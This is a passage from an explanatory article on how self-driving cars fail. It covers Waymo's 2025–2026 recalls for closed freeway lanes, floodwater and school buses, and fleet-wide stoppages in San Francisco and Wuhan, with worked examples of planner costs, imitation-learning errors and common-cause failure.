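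Attackers also have cruder options, such as stealing a stop sign or covering it with a bag. These endanger human drivers too, and somebody will probably notice and report the problem. An altered sign that still looks normal to people could stay in place for much longer.

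## Seeing the scene and choosing wrongly

A car can detect a hazard correctly and still choose a bad path. In April 2026 a driverless Waymo car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The fault lay in the software's decision to continue; the sensors had worked, and nobody had tampered with the car or the road.

### How a planner compares paths

Planning software typically generates many candidate paths for the next several seconds and gives each one a cost. In a simple version, the cost is a weighted sum:

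cost = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

Each *c* measures something bad about the path, such as the risk of a collision, a broken traffic rule or hard braking. Each weight *w* sets how much that measure counts relative to the others. The planner chooses the path with the lowest weighted total and repeats this several times a second. Engineers can set the weights by hand or have software infer them from human driving. An end-to-end model may contain no list of weights, but it still has to trade one danger against another.

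In a hypothetical example, a car is on a freeway beside a lane closed off by cones. Debris partly blocks the car's lane, and another vehicle is close behind. The planner evaluates three paths.

| Path | Collision risk (weight 100) | Entering a closed lane (weight 20) | Hard braking (weight 10) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past the debris | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Brake hard and stay in lane | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
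| Drive between the cones | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 26 |

Driving between the cones has the lowest total penalty because the closed lane looks empty and the penalty for entering it is low. The path's other penalties add up to only 6, while braking has a total of 40, so the car will enter the lane whenever the penalty for entering it is below 34.

Raising the penalty to 50 corrects the choice, as long as the software recognizes the closure. Suppose it estimates only a 30 percent chance that the lane is closed and scales the penalty to match. The penalty falls to 15 and the total to 21, so the car drives between the cones again. To keep it out, the engineers would have to raise the full penalty above 113.

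A heavy penalty for entering a closed lane is a poor substitute for good recognition, because it can keep the car from swerving into one to avoid a crash. If both paths in the open lane carried a crash risk of 0.9, each would score at least 90, where lower is better. With a penalty of 50, entering a plainly closed lane would score 56, and the car would sensibly swerve into it. With a penalty of 120, entering it would score 126, and the car would stay in the open lane and probably crash.

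The planner's risk calculation also includes only the dangers it predicts. If its predictions extend five seconds ahead, they cover less than 500 feet of road at 65 miles per hour. Road workers half a mile farther on add nothing to the calculated risk, so the penalty for entering the lane has to account for the danger to them. A human driver knows why the cones are there, even without seeing the workers.

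### Thirteen entries in April and May

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in the spring of 2026, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six were in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

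On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into the closed lane beside them. Waymo attributed this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognize the zone would be a perception error, as in Phoenix. Wrong priorities would be closer to the invented example, in which the car may detect that the lane is closed and still rate something else as worse.

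Waymo did not name the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars each cause affected. Its fix suggests that the software's priorities were part of the problem, because the update gives construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. The update also recognizes the zones better and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one.

That last change addresses a separate problem. Waymo described its defect as covering cars that enter a zone and then drive through it "at speed". An attentive driver might swerve between cones to avoid a crash, but would then slow down and look for a way out. A scoring formula could produce the cars' behavior if it penalized crossing the line of cones but not each second spent beyond it. The car would then incur the same penalty for leaving as for entering, and none for staying. Waymo has not said that its software works this way.

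Waymo took its cars off freeways again on May 19, and on June 8 its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all with its fifth-generation system. The company began installing new software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25 and finished installing the software by June 29. It also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a work zone. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that none of the 13 entries had led to a collision or an injury.

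### Eleven more in the autumn

The remedy did not keep the cars out for long. Waymo's next filing (26E086) reports eight more entries between October 1 and November 6. According to the filing, as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On November 9, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

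Eight entries in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an entry to be reasonably confident that its update had reduced the rate at all. These entries came in clusters, so the wait would have had to be even longer.

California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving took effect on November 11. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited two recent incidents. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The other involved an attempt to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock on Highway 280. Before returning to freeways, Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It plans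 to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

Waymo filed its second closed-lane recall on November 19. Rivers reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles running the fifth or sixth generation of the system. The June recall covered only the fifth, so the sixth evidently has the same weakness or a similar one. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from entries into closed lanes and was still working on a remedy.

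It is hard to tell why the June software fell short. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting it to the California regulator but linking to the recall filing. This could mean errors in perception, planning or both. The words "reduce exposure" suggest that the November update was meant partly to route cars away from closures, which would do little to change how they behave at the cones.

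Waymo's engineers knew about closed lanes, had examples from two regions and had changed both the cars' recognition and their priorities, but the cars still drove into closed lanes a few months later. Something similar happened with the Go program KataGo, which lost to a slight variation of a trick after its developer had trained it against the original.

### Slowing down for a flood

In April, an empty Waymo car encountered floodwater on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a flooded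 lane on higher-speed roads. The filing leaves the cause blank, so any explanation has to be inferred from the car's behavior.

Slowing down is the right response to a wet road, where the main danger is losing grip. It does little good in deep water, which can stall a car or carry it away however slowly it is moving. The software may have responded to a flood as if it were a very wet road.

The software may instead have recognized the danger but given it too little weight. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that it assigns driving slowly through water a penalty of 1 if the water is shallow and 100 if it is deep. Stopping has a penalty of 20 either way, since the driver behind may not expect it. If the software estimates a 10 percent chance of deep water, driving slowly has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9. That is less than 20, so the car drives in. If the penalty for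 deep water is 1,000, the expected penalty is 100.9, and the car stops.

This might also explain why the defect occurred only on faster roads. Stopping in a fast lane is more dangerous than stopping on a quiet street, so a planner would need stronger evidence of deep water before stopping.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to limit where and when all 3,791 affected vehicles could drive while it worked on a final remedy. These limits are a sensible precaution against floods that can be forecast, but they don't help when a water main bursts on a dry afternoon, because the cars still respond to deep water the same way.

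### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other recall of November 19 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Waymo's account in Claims Journal, the car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. The car presumably stopped as instructed, then set off again when it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished updating its software on November 6, before filing the recall.

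If so, the software had trouble retaining an instruction, much as Uber's software in Tempe lost its record of which way the woman with the bicycle had been walking. Several production cars can store a speed-limit sign for up to a minute after it leaves view, so the basic technique is not new. An officer's signal is harder to store because it has no fixed place or duration. It applies until the officer waves the car on, walks away or lets the traffic lights take over again.

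A self-driving car may drive into crossing traffic if it drops an officer's stop signal from memory too soon, or sit at the intersection after the officer has left if it keeps the signal too long. Human drivers rarely need a timer for this because they know that the officer stopped them to let other vehicles cross, and that those vehicles will keep coming even while a truck blocks the view.

A Waymo car failed in a similar way at the rolling roadblock, where it tried to get past the police. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan explains that California police use such a "traffic break" to open a gap in traffic, often so that crews can clear debris or a crash. A patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California and was confused the first time,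 but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

Hogan infers that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that companies will have to solve its many odd situations as they come up, "recall by recall". The first claim is persuasive, but the second is more doubtful because the June recall did not prevent the October entries. Hogan also treats a car's learning as similar to a person's, although Hogan handled the first traffic break correctly without having learned anything about them.

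### Small errors that grow

Many planners learn at least partly by imitating recorded human drivers. The simplest method, behavioral cloning, trains a model to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation. It has a weakness that engineers miss when they check those predictions one at a time.

Good drivers are nearly always in a good position, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car that has drifted half a meter toward a barrier. A model trained on those recordings is therefore less likely to correct the drift. A small mistake puts the car in a position slightly unlike those in the recordings, where the model is more likely to make another mistake and move the car into a position even less like them.

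A short calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose a trip involves *T* decisions, and the model gets each one wrong with probability *ε* as long as it is in situations like those in its recordings. In the worst case, its first mistake puts it in unfamiliar territory and it gets every later decision wrong as well. If the first mistake comes at decision *t*, the total number of mistakes is *T* − *t* + 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular decision is at most *ε*. Adding up the possibilities gives

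expected mistakes ≤ *ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

For long trips this is close to *εT*²/2, so doubling the trip length roughly quadruples the bound. If the model always recovered immediately, the expected number of mistakes would be only *εT*.

If a model makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 familiar decisions, the expected number of mistakes over ten seconds is 0.01 with immediate recovery and about 0.5 in the worst case. Over 100 seconds, the figures are 0.1 and about 50. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this form in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). The bound is an upper limit on expected mistakes, and real systems usually do much better because many small steering errors are easy to correct.

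In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The model drives, and an expert labels what it should have done in each situation it reached. The developers add these labels to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. If the labels show the model how to recover from its own mistakes, the number of mistakes can grow only roughly in proportion to *T*, the number of time steps.

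Letting a half-trained model drive on public roads is dangerous, so developers often create mistakes artificially for it to learn from. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for their model to drive well by pure imitation. They then altered some of the recorded paths to put the car in bad positions and trained the model to recover. Reinforcement learning in simulation serves much the same purpose in newer systems.

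This problem is likely in a closed freeway lane, because recordings of good drivers rarely show a car that is already behind a row of cones and has to get out. A model trained mostly on such recordings could enter the lane through one bad decision, with little training in how to leave it. This fits the way Waymo's cars continued through the zones, but the company has not blamed imitation, and a planner with badly chosen penalties could do the same.

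### Copying a sign of braking instead of its cause

An imitating model can also learn the wrong reason for a driver's action. *ChauffeurNet* describes a model whose inputs included the car's recent motion. In the recordings, a car about to stop at a stop sign was usually slowing already, so the model could predict the stop from the slowing alone, without using the sign. When the model itself was driving, no human driver slowed the car first, so the car could pass the sign without stopping.

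The shortcut of repeating the driver's last action works very well on recorded data. Suppose a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 20 seconds, and a model makes ten predictions a second. If the model always repeats the driver's last action, it will be right 99.5 percent of the time. But when the model drives the car, the last action is its own, so if it starts a trip without braking, it will never brake.

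*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the light may learn to brake whenever it is on. If the light is hidden, the model has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead. Extra information can therefore make a model that imitates human drivers drive worse. Bansal and colleagues addressed the stop-sign problem by hiding the car's past motion in half of the training examples.

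The car that lost sight of the officer could have been relying on a shortcut of this kind. In most recordings, an officer's raised hand probably stays in view until the officer waves the cars on, so a model could learn to treat the absence of a raised hand as permission to go. That shortcut fails when a truck passes between the car and the officer, because the hand is hidden but the officer hasn't given permission. This explanation is a guess, since Waymo mentioned only the obstruction in its account.

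More examples of the same ordinary scenes would not help, because the shortcut is correct in all of them. The training data need scenes in which the sign or the cause occurs without the other. Such scenes are rare because the two usually occur together, which is also why models tend to learn the shortcut.

### Whether reasoning models do better

Some developers hope that models trained on language will learn what cones and police signals are for, since many texts explain it. Results so far, including those for NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, are encouraging but limited.

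In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA compared a reasoning model with a version that produced only a path. On difficult scenes, the reasoning model's predicted paths were up to 12 percent closer to the ones human drivers took, though this does not mean it made 12 percent fewer dangerous choices. It also had fewer close encounters with other road users in simulation.

The model in Luke Rowe and colleagues' *Poutine* (2025) won that year's Waymo challenge for end-to-end driving from camera images. The challenge used rare situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of ordinary driving. Human raters had judged possible paths in each scene on a scale up to 10, and the model scored 7.99 on the official test. On a separate set of scenes, an earlier version scored 8.12, almost the same as the score for the paths the human drivers had taken.

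That is a strong result for a small research model, but the challenge tested only a few seconds of planning from a fixed recording. The model's chosen path did not affect what happened next, so the test could not reveal errors that compound. A good average can also hide a few terrible choices, which matter most here.

The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. *ReasonBreak* found a weak connection between a model's written reasoning and its path, so a model could write that a lane was closed and still plan a path into it. Rule-based checks helped planners in the *Dash2Sim* road-works test, but none of those planners reasoned in language, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped as much.

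Waymo already has a component of this type. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a vision-language model that helps the company's cars interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. If that model was running in the cars that encountered cones in 2026, it did not stop all of those cars from entering coned-off areas.

### What people do at cones and floodwater

People drive into closed lanes and floodwater too, as defenders of driverless cars can point out. Around 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones. In a 2024 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 64 percent of highway contractors reported that vehicles had crashed into their work zones in the previous year. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that more than half of all flood drownings happen when somebody drives into dangerous floodwater.

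The reply is strongest for floods, because sober people looking straight at the water misjudge its depth and drive in, sometimes past a barrier. The San Antonio incident is therefore a doubtful example of an error no attentive human would make, even though the car had detected that the water might be impassable.

It is less convincing for closed lanes. Many work-zone deaths come from ordinary collisions in open lanes, such as when a driver runs into the end of a queue. Others involve people who were drunk or looking at a phone. These figures also count crashes, and none of Waymo's 24 reported entries involved one, so the same entries by human drivers would not appear in the crash data.

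Nobody counts how often human drivers enter closed freeway lanes. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so the 11 autumn entries came to about one per 2 million miles on all roads. The rate per freeway mile must have been considerably higher. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and at one entry per 2 million miles they would enter closed freeway lanes more than 4,000 times a day, but the true number could be well above or below that. Waymo's filings on the spring freeway entries and the flood give no human rates either.

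For closed lanes, the best way to compare self-driving cars with human drivers would be to count how many people drove between the cones near Burlingame on the night of November 9. Many human drivers must have passed the cones that night, and they would have faced the same layout, lighting and traffic. Waymo's cars record their surroundings as they drive, so the company could probably make at least a partial count itself.

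## When every car runs the same software

Three Waymo cars entered the closure near Burlingame, probably because all three had the same weakness. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one defect, or the loss of one service, makes many vehicles fail in the same way. It can cause a cluster of failures in a single day that would be almost impossible if the cars failed independently.

### Seven entries in one day

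Suppose 100 people drive past a freeway closure in one night, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of entering it, whatever the others do. With *p* = 0.001, the probability that exactly seven of them enter is

C(100, 7) × *p*⁷ × (1 − *p*)⁹³

If 100 human drivers each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of driving into a closed lane, the chance that exactly seven would do so is about 1.5 in 100 billion. Yet seven Waymo cars drove into a closed lane in the Bay Area on May 18, 2026.

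Now suppose 100 cars share a defect that matters only at an unusual kind of closure, which comes up on one night in 100. On that night each car has a 10 percent chance of entering the closed area, and on other nights it has none. A car's average chance per night is still 1 in 1,000, but the entries are clustered on the nights with that kind of closure.

| | Independent drivers | Cars with the shared defect |
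|---|---|---|
| Average number of entries | One every ten nights | One every ten nights |
| Seven or more entries in one night | Once in about 190 million years | Once in about four months |
| Chance of 100 nights with no entry | 1 in 22,000 | 37% |

The last row shows why testing can miss a shared defect. In 100 nights the cars pass a closure 10,000 times, and if those passes were independent, a clean record would practically rule out a 1-in-1,000 fault. But the passes cover only 100 different nights, so with the shared defect, the record could easily be clean because the unusual closure has not come up yet.

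Human drivers can also make the same mistakes as one another. Badly placed cones can mislead several people in a row, and some will follow the car in front. But people differ in eyesight, habits and experience, so a layout that confuses one driver will usually be clear to most of the others. Cars with the same sensors and software vary much less.

### The school bus recall

In the fall of 2025, a software update gave Waymo's cars a new fault. Drivers in every US state must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for these buses and then drive on too early.

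NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to two parts of the software. One was a set of existing features that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and had not caused the problem before. The other was a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do, introduced in the August 20 release. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the path.

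To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a car moves on whenever it estimates a more than 50 percent chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle. For a stopped school bus, the old method puts that chance at 20 percent, so the car waits. The new method predicts traffic better overall but puts the chance at 60 percent for the same bus, so the car goes, even though the rule about priority vehicles hasn't changed.

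| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the software release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | First known case: a car slows to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| September 25 to November 14 | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations related to the fault |
| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such events find the fault |
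| October 30 | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix in all 3,067 affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

The fix stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo reported no collisions and pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they drove past. But the law requires drivers to stop because a child can step out from behind a bus with very little warning. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that in one of the incidents in Austin, Texas, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

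NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency inferred from this one incident and the fleet's mileage that there had very likely been others. The same inference would be weak for a human driver, because one person's mistake is little evidence of how others drive.

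### Whether the fix worked

Austin's school district told Waymo on November 20 that it had recorded 19 violations, including five after Waymo's November 5 letter to the district about its software updates. Those five do not clearly show that the updates failed, because Waymo did not finish installing them until November 17 and the cars involved may not have had them yet.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the company installed its fix. The district's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January, including one on about January 12, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of Waymo's cars to review whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that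 most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

The fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period since then includes roughly 36 weeks of school. If half the incidents fell in each period, the weekly rate would have dropped by about three quarters, even though the fleet was growing. But if most of the later incidents came in the first few months, the initial improvement was probably much smaller. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can check, because the total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

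Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record and pursue the violation.

The later incidents may also have had other causes. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes an Austin case in which the car stopped behind the bus and passed it only after getting help from a remote worker in Michigan. Even at the start, the August release was probably not the only cause. Waymo's engineers were investigating an *increase* in the rate at which cars passed school buses, so the earlier rate was presumably above zero. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine passings since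 May 2025, three months before the release.

### How often people pass stopped buses

Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company's Safety Board considered how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures.

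The best-known estimate of how often drivers illegally pass school buses comes from the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, which asks American school bus drivers to count illegal passings on one day each year. Its recent counts scale up to roughly 40 million per school year. Americans drive 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is about one illegal passing every 80,000 miles.

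Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in the fall of 2025. At the human rate, it would have illegally passed about 24 buses a week, or more than 200 in the nine weeks before the fix was complete. Austin and Atlanta together had recorded a few dozen cases at most, so Waymo's claim is plausible even for the period when the fault was active.

The comparison is very rough, however. Bus drivers in the survey report every passing they notice, whereas the known Waymo cases come mostly from two school districts, and Waymo drove most of its miles in other cities. Neither count accounts for how often the vehicles met a school bus. A robotaxi that works late into the evening will drive many miles when no school buses are running.

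Even if the average driver passes more buses, this is clearly a failure no human would make. An attentive driver who had already stopped for the bus would be very unlikely to decide they were in its way.

### How an update can remove a skill

Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. Learned software is especially prone to regressions because retraining a network changes many of its internal values at once, and the same values contribute to many skills. Human drivers don't lose the ability to park when they take a course in night driving.

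An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still introduce new errors. Suppose accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent. The update may have corrected all the old errors but introduced new ones in 4 percent of cases, all of which the old version got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues call these new errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), and propose training methods that reduce them.

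Developers usually test a new release on a large library of simulated scenes, including recordings of past failures, to check that it still handles them. They may then install it on test cars with trained staff on board, then on a small part of the public fleet, and finally on the rest. Waymo installs its releases in stages and monitors the cars afterwards, which is how it found the September 22 case.

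Such tests are good at catching the return of a known fault but much worse at catching an interaction between two parts that each work properly. A team can score a prediction module by comparing its forecasts with what other road users did next, and can test a priority-vehicle feature with an approaching ambulance. Both could pass without anyone trying the new predictions on a parked school bus. Testing every combination is impractical, since 30 features form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and each would need many scenes.

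A test can also miss a fault by ending too early. Many of Waymo's cars responded correctly at first, then went wrong while the bus was still loading. A simulated scene that ended as soon as the car had stopped would have counted as a success. The recall report does not describe the tests that the August release passed, so this is only one way the fault could have gone undetected.

Staged installation catches frequent faults well but often misses rare ones. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. If only 5 percent of the fleet had been running the August release, there would have been about one citation every 12 weeks. Monitoring would pick up some cases that nobody cited, but a release whose trial stage fell during the summer vacation would meet almost no school buses.

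### Seven thousand dark signals

Cars can also fail together when they depend on the same service. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped mid-ride around the city. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many signals out at once, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in traffic for a reply.

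A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive ten. If a power cut raises that to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting. The next car to send a request will wait ten minutes, even though each answer takes no longer than before.

A small staff can usually handle requests from thousands of cars because the requests come at different times for different reasons. That staff is too small when one event makes all the cars send requests at once. Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The requests were sensible when the fleet was small, but they became a bottleneck as it grew.

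In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suspected a queueing problem before Waymo confirmed the backlog. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the cars' requests in the order they arrive may then achieve little, because the cars behind can't act on their answers until the car at the front moves. Smith suggests that companies are treating each car as independent when they should be managing the fleet as a system.

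Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That seems fair, since people also drive badly at dark intersections and police had to direct traffic at some. But human drivers do not all have to check with the same office before crossing. Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began an update that tells every car when there is a regional power cut, so the cars hesitate less at dark intersections.

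### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

The stoppage in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026 was more abrupt. Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of the road and stayed there. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m., according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Other accounts put the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100.

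Many of the stationary cars were on ring roads and other main routes. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that several drivers could not avoid the stationary cars and rear-ended them or one another. Police reported no injuries and said the preliminary cause was a system failure.

The same article attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a built-in instruction to stop where they were. This fits the account of one passenger, who recalled customer service saying there was a network fault. But it is not an official finding, and Baidu had still not published the cause when the service partly resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

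If the explanation is right, the cars followed a rule that makes some sense for one vehicle. Other drivers can usually get around a single car that loses contact and stops on a wide road, but when a hundred cars do this within minutes, they block the roads that police and company staff need to reach them. A safety rule for a fleet therefore has to be safe when every car applies it at once.

San Francisco had too few staff to respond to the cars' requests for help, whereas the cars in Wuhan had apparently lost their connection. More staff would help with only the first problem. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, addresses the second by requiring cars to respond reasonably on their own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

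The stoppage also affected cars that had not broken down. Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day, and when it reopened in August it served mainly the outer districts. China suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). A city that relied on robotaxis would lose much of its transport in such a suspension, whereas thousands of separate taxi drivers are unlikely to all stop working at once.

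### Making the cars less alike

Operators can reduce shared failures by keeping part of the fleet on the previous release for a while, or by giving each car a backup that works differently from its main system. The benefit of a backup depends on how much it differs from the main system.

Reliability engineers describe this with a number called *β*, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its backup. If each fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

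*βp* + (1 − *β*)²*p*²

Suppose two systems each have a failure probability *p* of 1 in 1,000 per use. With no common causes, both fail together once in a million uses. If 10 percent of failures have a common cause, both fail together about once in 10,000 uses, which is 100 times as often. If a safety layer relied on the planner's forecasts, *β*, the share of failures with a common cause, would be high for prediction errors.

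Writing the backup separately does not guarantee a low *β*. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Driving models trained on similar data probably also fail on the same inputs, since adversarial examples that fool one network can also fool others.

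### One correction for every car

The strongest argument for shared software is that a correction reaches every car, whereas each new human driver has to learn to stop for a school bus. Despite decades of driving lessons, fines and warning signs, Americans still pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. Waymo took 12 days to change how more than 3,000 cars behaved around school buses, and one day to apply its April 2026 flood restrictions to the whole affected fleet.

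This advantage should grow over the years. Every fault that engineers correct and add to their tests stays corrected, unless a later update reintroduces it undetected. Human drivers as a group don't accumulate experience this way, because beginners replace the skilled drivers who retire.

A software update helps only if the correction is right, and the second closed-lane recall shows that some corrections are wrong. An update can also introduce a new fault as quickly as it delivers a fix, within days. Installing updates gradually limits the harm from a bad one but prolongs the danger that a good one would remove.

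The number of times a fault repeats before it is fixed depends on the size of the fleet as well as the speed of the response. If a fault occurs *r* times per mile, the fleet drives *m* miles a week and the fix takes *t* weeks, the expected number of repeats is *r* × *m* × *t*. The school bus fix took eight weeks from the first known case, and the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. A fault that occurred once per million miles would have repeated about 16 times. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about five times its size in the fall of 2026. A fleet that size might drive 20 million miles a week, so the same fault would repeat 160 times in eight weeks.

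An operator can lower *m* while it works on *t* by keeping its cars away from the danger. In its November memo, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, School Transportation News reports. The restriction would have suspended service for about eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo could have asked for a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops during those hours, and the January violation suggests that it should have.

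## Recognising trouble and stopping safely

In an abrupt failure, the software usually gets something wrong and also fails to detect that it might be wrong. The second mistake matters because the car could otherwise respond safely by slowing down, leaving more room or sending a question to remote staff. In Tempe, Uber's software changed its label for the woman with the bicycle several times in under five seconds. Those changes were strong evidence that the label was unreliable, but Uber had not designed the software to slow the car in response.

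### Detecting unfamiliar objects

The simplest detector treats an object as unknown if the classifier gives no class a probability of at least, say, 90 percent. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel established this as the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The detector misses confident errors, such as the sofa that scored 99.1 percent as a vehicle. A threshold on the raw scores would catch the sofa, whose top score was 1, compared with 8 for the car. But ordinary training does not ensure that unfamiliar objects get low raw scores.

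A second method trains several models from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. Imagine two models that must choose between "vehicle" and "not a vehicle". If both give 50 percent, they agree that the image is ambiguous, perhaps because the object is far away. If one gives 99 percent and the other gives 1 percent, the average is also 50 percent, but the cause is different. Engineers separate the two cases with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1 bit when there are two options:

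disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits in the second. The second result suggests that the training data did not settle the question. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake.

A third method measures how far an input is from the training data. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it picks a class. Engineers record the average features *μ* of each class and how they vary together, in a matrix *Σ*. For a new object with features *z*, they calculate the Mahalanobis distance *d* to the nearest class:

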